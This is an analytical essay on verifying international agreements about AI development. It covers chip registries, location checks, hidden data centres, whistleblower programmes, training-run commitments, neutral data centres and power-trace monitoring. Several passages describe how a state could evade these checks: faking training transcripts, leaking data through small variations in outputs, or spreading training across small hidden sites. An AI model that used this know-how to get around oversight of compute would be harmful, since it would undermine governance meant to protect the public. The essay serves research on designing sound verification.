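Common rules of this kind could conflict with competition law. Amodei acknowledges that some of the coordination he wants is "legally challenging" and would need government support. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If several companies agree to delay better products, their customers lose the benefit of competition, whatever the reason for the agreement.

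Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that barred members from bidding against each other on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Court held that competitors cannot justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. The case for slowing AI development together rests on a similar claim, that competition drives companies to neglect safety.

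In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. They settled by promising to stop, without admitting that they had done it. This precedent differs in that the alleged agreement delayed a safety improvement, whereas AI companies would be delaying products to improve safety. A court might find the difference important, but a company's lawyers could not count on it.

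Companies can usually share information about accidents or help write technical standards with little antitrust risk, as long as they do not use the meetings to fix prices or output. A company may also slow down on its own and let an embedded evaluator confirm it. The risk grows when one company's restraint depends on another's promise, as in the simultaneous pause that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed in June. Specifying such a pause more precisely makes it easier to verify, but also makes it look more like an agreement to restrict output.

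Congress could exempt a safety agreement from antitrust law, or impose the limits itself so that the companies would not need an agreement. Amodei's proposed legislation would impose the limits directly. But an American law could not apply to models that Chinese developers train and use in China. For those models, he relies on coordination between governments, which he says must take the difficulty of verifying compliance seriously.

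## Counting AI chips and finding hidden data centres

An evaluator inside Anthropic or OpenAI can examine only the models and computers that the company reveals. If the United States and China agreed to limit their most advanced models, each would also want to know whether the other was training one at an undisclosed site. Most proposals for detecting such training start with the AI chips.

Baker and colleagues note that high-end AI chips are specialised, and that training a leading model takes thousands of them for several months. By comparison, a developer's training data and algorithms take up little physical space, and electricity and water have many other uses. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that a handful of companies design the chips and make them in fewer than 20 factories.

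A list of chips and their locations is also less sensitive than a record of what they compute. The list might help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same risk when they told each other where their nuclear missile bases were.

### Four questions for the Verifier

Baker and colleagues divide the Verifier's task into four questions:

- Did the Prover use its declared chips as it claims, for example to train a particular model on particular data?
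- Do the declared models, data and code have the properties that the agreement requires, such as an acceptable result on a safety test?
- Is all the use of its known data centres accounted for?
- Does it have data centres, or scattered collections of chips, that it has not declared?

If all four questions have satisfactory answers, the Prover cannot have broken the rules on a large scale. The scheme builds on the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of asking whether a state's declaration is both correct and complete.

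A party that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. Suppose inspectors would catch a false claim about a declared site 90% of the time but a hidden site only 30% of the time. The whole regime would then deter cheating little better than a 30% chance of detection. Small breaches of several kinds can also add up to a large one, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each kind well below the limit in the agreement.

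Finding hidden sites depends mainly on knowing where the chips are. The other questions require devices or records that show what the chips compute.

### Following chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips rather than data centres. There are tens of thousands of data centres, and most contain no AI chips. Some run classified government networks, whose owners would resist inspection. Inspectors would only be looking for AI chips anyway.

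The basic tool is a registry in which owners report how many AI chips they have and where, and notify a regulator when they sell or move any. Factory output and sales records provide a separate total to compare with the registry. If factories ship a million chips in a year and owners register 970,000, the Verifier knows that 30,000 are missing, but not where they went.

Counting works best for new chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, points out that if every new chip enters a monitored channel, the Verifier has to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement begins. But that search would be enormous. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. It has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but has matched only 15 per cent of the total to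 specific buildings. Governments could learn much more by compelling companies to disclose their records. Even so, a registry 99 per cent complete would miss about 200,000 chips, enough for one of the largest data centres of 2025.

Response times can also help to establish a chip's location. Servers in several known places send the chip a message and time the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Several such measurements narrow down the region but don't identify the building. The chip signs each reply with a secret digital key, and if someone extracts the key, another device can answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand attack by a capable state that possessed them. In 2024 they thought secure versions were at least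 two years away.

The United States may soon require location checks on exported chips. The original text of the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to impose the checks, as quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include the chip designer Nvidia, objected in March 2026 that the requirements were untested and might be unworkable. Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

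At the end of November Nvidia said it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking technology (The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). By early December congressional leaders had approved adding the bill to the annual defence legislation (Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*), but Congress had not yet passed it.

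The bill accepts inspections, sworn statements by companies, or signals from the chips. Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank, found that signals would be the cheapest option. Signals are also the hardest to evade, whereas a sworn statement depends on the honesty of the person who signs it.

The bill is a one-sided model for a treaty. It covers American chips that go abroad, so it would give Beijing no information about data centres in the United States and give Washington none about chips made in China. Each government would also have to trust that the other had not built a weakness into the location system, so both would need to examine its design.

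### Counting chips on site

Inspections need no new technology. Under Scher and Thiergart's scheme, countries would declare their AI data centres and the chips in each, and inspectors would check a random sample in person. Between visits, security cameras would show whether anyone had removed chips. MIRI's *Summary* compares these visits to inspections under the START nuclear treaties. MIRI, the research institute where Scher and Thiergart work, wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, so it has a stake in showing that verification is possible. But it acknowledges that inspections would require a tighter agreement than remote checks.

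Inspectors would not have to count everything. Suppose that 1 per cent of the chips at a site are not as declared, because they are missing or of a different type. If inspectors check 300 at random, the chance that they find at least one discrepancy is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The number of checks needed is almost the same for a site with 20,000 chips as for one with 200,000. It depends far more on the share of entries that are wrong. If only 0.1 per cent are wrong, inspectors who check 300 entries have a 26 per cent chance of finding a discrepancy, and they need to check about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance.

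How inspectors draw the sample also matters. If a country declares a million chips in ten equal data centres and 10,000 have disappeared from one of them, inspectors who visit one data centre at random have a 10 per cent chance of choosing the right one. If they instead draw 300 chips at random from the national list and look for each at its declared location, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. That would probably take them to all ten sites, which is slower and gives the hosts more to object to. China was building a network of more than 250 AI data centres in 2025, according to *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* by Strider, a company that sells intelligence on such matters.

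A discrepancy would not prove that the Prover had cheated. Data centres constantly replace faulty parts, and an honest operator whose records were wrong for 1 per cent of its chips would produce an average of three discrepancies in every 300 checks. Baker and colleagues propose that the Verifier first ask for an explanation and then concentrate its inspections on the doubtful site. In extreme cases it could demand that the Prover switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation.

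Random checks of declared chips also cannot detect undeclared ones, so the Verifier needs other methods to find them.

### Satellite images and electricity use

Epoch AI finds data centres by combining building permits, company documents and satellite images. Cooling equipment is the feature that best distinguishes a data centre from other large buildings. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one layer of independent evidence for future AI agreements, since company publications are not enough by themselves.

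Electricity use is another clue to hidden data centres. xAI's Colossus data centre ran about 200,000 chips on 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 10,000 hidden chips would draw about 15 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart give a slightly lower figure per chip, with 5,000 Nvidia H100s drawing about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. By the same comparison, 15 megawatts would supply nearly 14,000 homes.

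The company supplying this power could hardly overlook it, but a foreign government might, because many factories use as much. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which counts only buildings already labelled as data centres. 404 Media's *researchers are hunting america for hidden datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that it could miss many sites below 100 megawatts, and that together these could hold a significant amount of computing power. Epoch AI's search relies largely on public records, which a government with something to hide would not publish.

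A hidden data centre with 10,000 H100 chips could break an agreement that banned training above a fixed amount of compute. If each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the site would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That is over three times the European Union's threshold for systemic risk and about a third of California's threshold. The leading developers now use far more, so the site would probably not put its owner ahead of them.

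The search also becomes harder each year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing a chip can do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. If that continued, work that needs 15 megawatts today would need less than 4 in three years. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed. At the rate Scher and Thiergart cite, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

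For this reason, Baker and colleagues do not think verification can keep any particular level of capability out of reach indefinitely. They want verification to cover the most advanced models at any given time, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

A data centre is also hard to hide because many people must help build and run it. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out most of the people who build and maintain the data centres. A secret project would also need suppliers, guards and accountants. Any of them could expose it, and a Verifier could start listening to them without waiting for new technology.

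Baker and colleagues propose a whistleblower programme in which the Prover would regularly send relevant employees to a building the Verifier controls. There they could privately read the declarations about their own work and say whether anything was false. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so the employer could not tell who had reported something. The Verifier could offer rewards for accurate reports, and other countries could offer asylum.

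Rewards have a precedent in financial regulation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines their information helps it collect. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would offer the same share for reports of chip smuggling, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

The chance that someone reports a hidden site depends heavily on how much the people who know about it fear punishment. If 300 people know about the site and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 95 per cent, the same as in the sample of chips. If fear of punishment cuts each person's chance to 0.01 per cent, the chance of any report falls to 3 per cent. People are also not independent of each other in the way that randomly chosen chips are, since a single arrest can frighten all of them.

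Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons network, is a discouraging precedent. It had a huge staff, but it operated for about 16 years before Vladimir Pasechnik defected. Many of his colleagues probably knew only their own part of the work.

The proposed visits would not fully solve this problem. A state that punishes disclosure would be unlikely to send anyone from a hidden site. Baker and colleagues reply that the Verifier could use publications and social media to check whether the right people had come, and that employees who came under false pretences could reveal the deception. This might work for well-known researchers, but less well for electricians. Even a truly private conversation may not reassure someone whose family the state can still reach. Open societies punish some disclosures too, and an American who told a foreign inspector about a classified military project would risk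 prison.

Interviews could reveal a violation that nobody meant to disclose. Inspectors might notice, for example, that an engineer's account of the past year does not match the company's declarations. The parties would agree on the questions in advance to protect secrets, but this would also give the Prover time to prepare the answers. Reliable lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

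Intelligence agencies do not need the Prover's permission, so they are the most useful against a state that silences its citizens. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies. A smaller country could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States, since each has its own reasons to watch the other. But agencies may be unable to publish their evidence without exposing its source, as in the dispute over Chinese hacking. They can also be wrong, as American agencies were about Iraq before 2003.

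All these methods may weaken as AI systems take over more of the engineering, because a secret project would then need fewer researchers. It would still need people to build and maintain the data centre.

### Smuggled chips

US export controls have tested how well a government can track chips after they are sold. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that in March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, who sponsored the whistleblower bill, cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each. At about $30,000 per chip, eight such deals would pay for some 27,000 chips, although the real number could be smaller because buyers usually pay for whole servers. Nvidia calls the known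 diversion "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing power China already has. Even if that is true, the smuggled chips could fill several data centres like the one in the example above.

The most prominent case concerns Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed helped to supply restricted chips to China. Megaspeed says it follows export rules. If the allegations are true, Nvidia's sales records correctly listed the first buyer but did not show where the chips ended up. Regular location checks are meant to provide that information.

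Unlike export controls, an agreement with China would commit the Chinese government to declaring its chips, whatever their origin. But Chinese companies that declared smuggled chips would give the United States evidence against themselves and their suppliers. To get a complete list, the United States would probably have to promise not to punish past purchases.

### Training spread over many sites

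Developers usually train a large model in one or a few data centres, because the chips must constantly exchange results. Researchers in distributed training are reducing how much the chips need to communicate, so that sites far apart can work on the same model. Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centres. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect released a model with 32 billion parameters that it had refined using computers around the world, though at a far smaller scale than that of the leading developers.

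Scher and Thiergart consider a training run that needs 100,000 H100s. These would be easy to detect in one place, but 20 sites with 5,000 each would draw only about 6 megawatts per site. They think a state might accept an extra cost of, say, 30 per cent to avoid detection. A limit that applied only to very large data centres would therefore encourage cheats to use smaller ones, as MIRI also warns.

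Spreading the work across sites also gives the Verifier more chances to detect it, since finding one site is enough to start asking questions. If the Verifier had an independent 10 per cent chance of finding each of the 20 sites, it would find at least one 88 per cent of the time. With a 2 per cent chance for each, it would do so only 33 per cent of the time. Whether distributed training defeats satellite searches thus depends on how much harder sites are to spot as they get smaller, and nobody has measured that against a government trying to hide them.

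Splitting hidden chips across many small sites makes data centres harder to find, but it does less to defeat chip tracking. Twenty unregistered sites with 5,000 chips each leave the same gap between factory output and the registry as one site with 100,000.

### Chips made in China

That comparison requires reliable figures for factory output. A Verifier could get these figures for Nvidia's chips from a few companies, mostly in Taiwan. China also makes AI chips, and the Verifier would need inspectors or cameras in Chinese factories to count them. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, a US Commerce Department official, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. This is a tiny share of the world's stock, but hiding 5 per cent of Huawei's output would provide the 10,000 chips in the earlier example.

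Scher and Thiergart think that monitoring the most specialised chipmaking machines could prevent large-scale secret production for years. American export controls on chips and machines keep production concentrated in fewer countries, which makes it easier to monitor. The Match Act, one of the bills that Congress was considering in December, would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to sell China less chipmaking equipment, according to The Standard. But the same controls give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain, as Scher and Thiergart acknowledge. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, and the more China depends on its own chips, the less anyone can learn from American sales records about what it has.

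### Consumer hardware

The lower the limit on undeclared computing power, the more kinds of hardware the Verifier has to track. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming processors can do as much as 33 H100s. At that rate, matching 10,000 H100s would take about 30,000 gaming processors, and they would work together less efficiently. MIRI judges that most consumer hardware is not yet powerful enough to need monitoring. A secret project that pooled thousands of home computers would also involve many people, so Baker and colleagues expect whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be more likely than a chip registry to reveal it.

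This may change as algorithms improve. If a few dozen high-end chips became enough to train a dangerous model, the Verifier would have to check that nobody had assembled a hundred gaming processors. Governments could hardly do that without intruding on ordinary computer owners. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of AI chips.

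## Checking what a declared data centre computes

A Verifier can find every large data centre and count its chips and still not know what the chips are computing. They might be training a model for hospitals or one that writes cyber weapons. Shavit points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that both kinds of training need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data.

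Handing over the model, data and code would show whether a computation obeyed a rule but expose the Prover's secrets. The parties therefore need a way to prove compliance while keeping the computation secret. A zero-knowledge proof does this by showing that a statement is true and revealing nothing else. Harack and colleagues consider it impractical for large AI systems so far, because it takes an enormous amount of extra computing. The main proposals instead combine simpler cryptography with hardware that both sides have inspected.

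### Snapshots of a model in training

Shavit assumes that the Prover will cheat only if it can still appear to comply, so the design does not depend on norms. It starts with firmware, the basic software built into a chip, which pauses the chip at random moments and copies the part of the model in the chip's memory. The Prover keeps this snapshot, and the chip calculates a hash of it, a short string that the Verifier can collect later.

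Anyone with the snapshot can recalculate the hash, but nobody can feasibly recover the snapshot from the hash or find a different snapshot with the same hash. The hash is therefore a cryptographic commitment, which fixes a piece of data without revealing it. The snapshot times have to be random because the Prover could otherwise load harmless weights just before each snapshot.

The Prover also keeps a training transcript, which contains the training data in the order the model received them, the settings, and full snapshots of the model saved during training. When inspectors find a hash on a chip, the Prover must produce a transcript that leads to the matching snapshot. If the transcript shows forbidden data or more computing than allowed, it is evidence of a violation by the Prover.

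The Verifier tests whether a transcript is genuine by repeating parts of the training. It takes two saved copies of the model that are, say, 1,000 steps apart, starts from the earlier one, feeds in the recorded data and checks that the result is close to the later one. Repeating a few such stretches takes far less computation than repeating the whole run. The checks run on a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides trust and that is not connected to outside networks. The Verifier learns only whether the checks succeeded.

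Inspectors would need to examine only a few chips. In Shavit's example, each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, so it has a 95 per cent chance (1 − e⁻³) of taking at least one in 30 days. If a tenth of a developer's chips are used for forbidden training throughout those 30 days, a randomly chosen chip has a 9.5 per cent chance of holding evidence, and inspectors who examine 24 chips have about a 91 per cent chance of finding some.

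The Prover might get around this check by faking the transcript. Researchers first developed the method, which repeats stretches of training, to settle who owned a model, and others soon found ways to defeat it. A state hiding a forbidden run would be harder to catch than a model thief, because it knows the true transcript and might spend more computing on the fake than on the original run. Shavit left this problem open but suggested partial remedies. The Verifier could keep some of its tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. The Prover could also be required to commit to its data and settings before training starts, when it cannot know what the snapshots will record.

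Committing to training data in advance does not suit reinforcement learning, because the data often come from the model's attempts at a task and do not exist when training starts. This gap matters more now than in 2023 because developers such as OpenAI use reinforcement learning on a large scale.

### The neutral data centre

Harack and colleagues also have the Prover commit first and reveal later, but they spell out where the revealing would happen. Their ideal is computing that no outsider can observe, but whose owner can later prove exactly and completely what it did. They know of no system that achieves this, and propose an approximation. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that two states have agreed not to train models on a list of dangerous biological documents. The scheme would work as follows:

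1. Inspectors from both states examine the Prover's data centre and a second one on neutral territory. Cameras and other sensors then show whether anyone alters the equipment, and controls on every connection ensure that no data enter or leave unnoticed.
2. The Prover trains its model in its own data centre. Hardware there issues commitments to the data, the code and the results, and the Verifier receives these short strings but not what they stand for.
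3. Later, the Prover sends the true data to the neutral data centre in encrypted form. Computers there recalculate the commitments. If the Prover has removed a forbidden document, the strings no longer match.
4. The Verifier sends a program that searches the training data for the documents on its list.
5. Both sides learn the result, and the neutral data centre deletes the data.

The Verifier never sees the training data, and the Prover does not need to see the full list, which might be dangerous to share. Each side can read the other's program in advance to check that it does not copy secrets, without seeing the sensitive contents.

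Even the results can reveal secret information. Each yes-or-no answer reveals little, but 20 well-chosen questions can distinguish between about a million possibilities (2²⁰), enough to pin down a secret number quite closely. Harack and colleagues see a similar danger in comparing secret data about electricity grids. The parties would therefore have to agree on how many questions the Verifier may ask and what kinds.

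They would also have to agree on the delay between a computation and its check. The Verifier wants a short delay, so that a breach cannot continue for months. The Prover would generally prefer a long one, because its secrets lose value over time.

Software may not be able to settle every case. Harack and colleagues suggest that a human assessor could then examine part of the data inside the neutral centre and send out a single yes or no for each question. Microsoft and Huawei have set some precedent by letting governments read their source code in tightly controlled rooms. Because assessors' memories can't be wiped like a computer's, they might have to accept a ban on working for any government or leading AI company for some years. In the most extreme version, they would live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most cases.

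A larger gap is that the scheme can check a computation only if everything that went into it passed through inspected equipment. A model that searches the internet or uses outside software exchanges data with systems that nobody has inspected, and Harack and colleagues concede that this may raise unresolvable problems. Much of what AI agents now do involves such exchanges. The scheme therefore suits rules about training on a fixed set of data better than rules about how deployed agents behave.

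### Commitments from the chip or from the network

Harack and colleagues describe two sources for the commitments in step 2. One is confidential computing, which lets a chip process data that its operator cannot read, and use a secret key inside the chip to sign a statement of exactly which code it ran. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips already have these features, so a first version could start quickly. But NVIDIA did not design the Hopper version to resist sophisticated physical attacks, and a state that operates its own data centre has physical access to the chips.

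The other source is new network hardware, which would issue commitments to all the data that pass through it. It would work with older chips and with chips that one side does not trust. Harack and colleagues think that devices outside the chip might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and deploy, but they say many questions remain about the difficulty, cost and timing of the network scheme at scale. A Prover could use both sources at once, so a cheater would have to defeat two separate systems.

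Adding new features to the chips themselves would take longer. NVIDIA and Huawei would probably have to cooperate, and the new chips would then take several years to make up a meaningful share of the world's stock.

Both sides would also have to trust the new chips. A leading AI chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. The known way to examine them all is to photograph and remove one layer after another, which destroys the chip, and the next chip made might be different. Inspectors could watch the chips being made, but that would expose some of the industry's most valuable trade secrets. Simpler chips made with older methods are easier to check but slower. This is a good reason to put the verifying hardware outside the AI chip, where it does not need the fastest components.

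Baker and colleagues would place network taps deeper inside the data centre. These devices intercept the data AI chips send to each other, which an analyst might use to work out whether the chips did only the declared work. One version, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, puts a secure processor beside the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. But nobody has yet shown how to infer a whole computation reliably from the traffic. Harack and colleagues doubt that recording every exchange is practical, because chips in the same group exchange enormous quantities of data. They would record only the data that enter and leave each group, or that enter and leave the data centre as a whole.

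*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) describes a design for the outermost of these checkpoints, a gateway that hashes everything passing between a data centre and the outside world. The paper cites an April 2026 Oxford survey, which found that no single technique gives sufficient assurance about a chip against a highly capable adversary. The gateway therefore contains no processor that both sides have to trust. Each side supplies some of the parts, and simple optical splitters give the other side a copy of what those parts send. This lets the Prover confirm that only hashes reach the Verifier, and lets the Verifier confirm that nobody has altered them.

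The gateway also needs random numbers to overwrite details of the traffic that the Prover might use to hide a message. If one side chose these numbers alone, it could use them to send its own messages. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

Nobody has yet built and tested the hardware. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with parts costing less than labour. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100,000 megabits a second. They point to existing equipment that runs at the higher speed, so closing the gap is probably an engineering task rather than a fundamental obstacle.

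The more serious weakness is that the Prover could hide information in small variations in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a fully occupied data centre with 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. The gateway is also meant only to keep the results of a secret computation from leaving, so the computation itself could still run. It fails even at this if the building has any other way to communicate.

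Harack and colleagues' neutral data centre relies on confidential computing, so even a perfect gateway would not remove the need to trust the AI chips. China might have to load its best models onto chips designed by an American company. Cutting the centre off from all networks would make a hidden flaw in the chips less useful to a thief. But the two governments would then find it harder to monitor the centre from outside, and Harack and colleagues have not settled how that monitoring would work.

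### Repeating the declared work

Hashes establish which data the Prover recorded, but not that the declared computation produced that data. Baker and colleagues, like Shavit, propose that physically secured chips repeat a sample of the declared work and compare the results. If the Prover reports that a model gave a certain answer, running the same model on the same input should give that answer again.

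An honest repetition of a computation may not give exactly the same result, because computers round numbers and the order of a calculation can change how they round. A machine that keeps three digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because it rounds 100.4 down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it rounds 100.8 up to 101. AI chips of different types may add in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026), a paper on reproducing such differences, notes that they can accumulate over a long run until an honest repetition ends with different weights. A Verifier that demands an exact match will therefore accuse honest developers, but accepting near matches leaves room for the hidden messages that worry Cankaya and colleagues.

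Recent work has narrowed this gap for inference, the running of a finished model. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes software that imitates the rounding of several types of NVIDIA chip and reproduces their outputs exactly. The Verifier doesn't need identical chips, and the Prover doesn't have to slow its own down. However, the Prover must record enough detail about how it ran the model and avoid certain operations whose order is unpredictable. The pattern of rounding errors can then show which hardware and software the Prover used. Cankaya and colleagues add that DeepSeek released software in April 2026 that makes its model's calculations repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed. If that holds up, a leading Chinese developer already has part of what such a check would need.

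Repeating inference exactly does not solve Shavit's problem of faked training transcripts. Baker and colleagues still list that problem as open, and want tests that can recognise data and code designed to pass a partial repetition.

### Accounting for all the computing

Repetition can check only the work the Prover declares. To find out whether the chips also did something else, Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting. The Verifier uses sensors in the data centre, such as power meters, to help estimate the chips' total computing, then subtracts the declared work.

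The total is the number of chips, multiplied by their maximum speed, their utilisation (the share of that speed they actually achieve) and the time. Suppose that 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, run at 40 per cent utilisation for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If the Prover has declared 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 8 per cent of the total is unexplained. But the total depends on the Verifier's estimate that utilisation was 40 per cent, and a 10 per cent error in that estimate can hide the discrepancy or double it. If utilisation was really 36 per cent, the chips did about 9.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than the Prover declared. If it was 44 per cent, nearly 17 per cent of the total is unexplained.

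A percentage error that is harmless in a small data centre could conceal a frontier model in a national total. The unexplained 8.7 × 10²³ FLOP would be enough to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, more than twice, but it is less than a tenth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. A million such chips running for a year would do about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and an unexplained 8 per cent of that is about 10²⁷, or ten times the threshold in California's law.

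A Prover that wants to hide computation also has a reason to understate its utilisation. To check, the Verifier could repeat some of the declared work on identical chips and measure their speed and power draw. Baker and colleagues count this as unfinished research too, because it requires a reliable estimate of the highest utilisation a given computation could achieve.

### Recognising training from electric current

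Electrical measurements can also help to show what kind of work a chip is doing. Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that even detailed power data could not reliably reveal this, but several experiments in 2026 suggest that this was too pessimistic, at least for single chips.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a probe to record 23.4 hours of current from the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 chip. In the hypothetical scenario, the operator had declared that the chip would only run a finished model or stand idle. Kimpson first recorded these permitted activities, then fitted software to flag anything that looked different, without showing it any examples of training. The software flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188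 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

Two other studies from 2026 trained software on labelled examples of the work it was meant to detect. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97 per cent accuracy using measurements of electrical current, and that Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 per cent on nine types of chip using readings from the chips. Against some disguises that were not in the training examples, detection fell to 43 per cent in Rahman and Tajdari's study and to between 48 and 88 per cent in Gargiulo and Kulp's. Gargiulo and Kulp raised their detection rate to at least 98 per cent with a second test, which looks for each update to the model. Flagging everything unfamiliar therefore seems more promising than trying to anticipate every disguise.

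Kimpson's results come from one chip and a very small model (168 million parameters), and the operator did not adapt its disguises to the detector. If every chip in a data centre of 10,000 had its own monitor, and each monitor produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the Verifier would receive more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The Verifier could perhaps ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would set off thousands at once, but nobody has tested this.

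The monitor also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the recording leaves out a permitted activity, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, so the Verifier notices the mistake. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may treat training as normal and raise no alarm. Kimpson found that even testing the monitor on known training did not always expose the fault. The Verifier would therefore have to control what the chip does during the recording.

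Close measurement of power brings back the trade-off between transparency and security. Harack and colleagues cite evidence that 1,000 power readings a second can be enough to extract data from a chip, even one that uses confidential computing. Kimpson's probe took almost 200,000 a second. One answer is to analyse the readings inside sealed equipment and release only the alarms. Even then, the method would suit a data centre whose operator has promised not to train at all. Where training is allowed, the readings might confirm that the chips are training but not that the training data comply with the rules.

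### What states could verify, and when

Harack and colleagues sort possible agreements into five families and judge how well states could verify each today and after five years of serious effort. For the last family, regulation, they judge data centres and weapons separately.

| Kind of agreement | Example | Verifiable today | After five years' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
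| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | Working together towards an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate data centres | Rules on what they compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate weapons | Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

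Given the political limits, a state that shares knowledge or chips must accept the risk of misuse. The agreements that states can already verify resemble older agreements on civilian nuclear energy and joint institutions. The last three rows list the agreements that would restrain the most dangerous AI.

Weapons are the hardest case for verification because they move, and a state that reveals where they are may lose them. Harack and colleagues suggest putting military AI hardware in a shipping container that both sides inspect and seal. The owner could then move it to a secret place while the container continued to send proof that it was intact. They call the idea highly speculative. The signals might reveal the container's location, and a broken chip would have to stay broken or go back to an inspection site.

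The "yes" for data centres is the most important entry in the table and the most open to dispute. The study reaches it despite pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can train models across many small sites and that armed forces use AI for secret work. But it assumes that major governments will put serious effort into verification, and acknowledges that without political will most AI computing will remain unverifiable. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the technology. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but expect that cheats will be able to evade the technical methods until research has made substantial progress.

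Security may be the hardest of these problems. Harack and colleagues note that no civilian AI data centre is thought able to withstand a determined attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities, and that reaching that standard would take years. The neutral data centre would have to reach it first. It would hold rival states' best models, at least briefly, which would make it one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. Its host could also seize the equipment if the agreement collapsed. Harack and colleagues suggest building several neutral centres in different countries so that the system doesn't depend on any one of them, but each additional centre would also need to be defended.

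Ordinary maintenance would also cause delays. Cankaya and colleagues use figures from Meta to estimate one unexpected failure for every 50,000 hours of chip use, or about 96 a day in a data centre with 200,000 chips. Not every failure requires opening the equipment, but if an inspector had to watch each repair, as Harack and colleagues think might be necessary, a single large site would need a permanent foreign team. Developers would also weigh the cost. Shavit expects companies to accept an extra 1 per cent on their computing bill much more readily than an extra 20 per cent.

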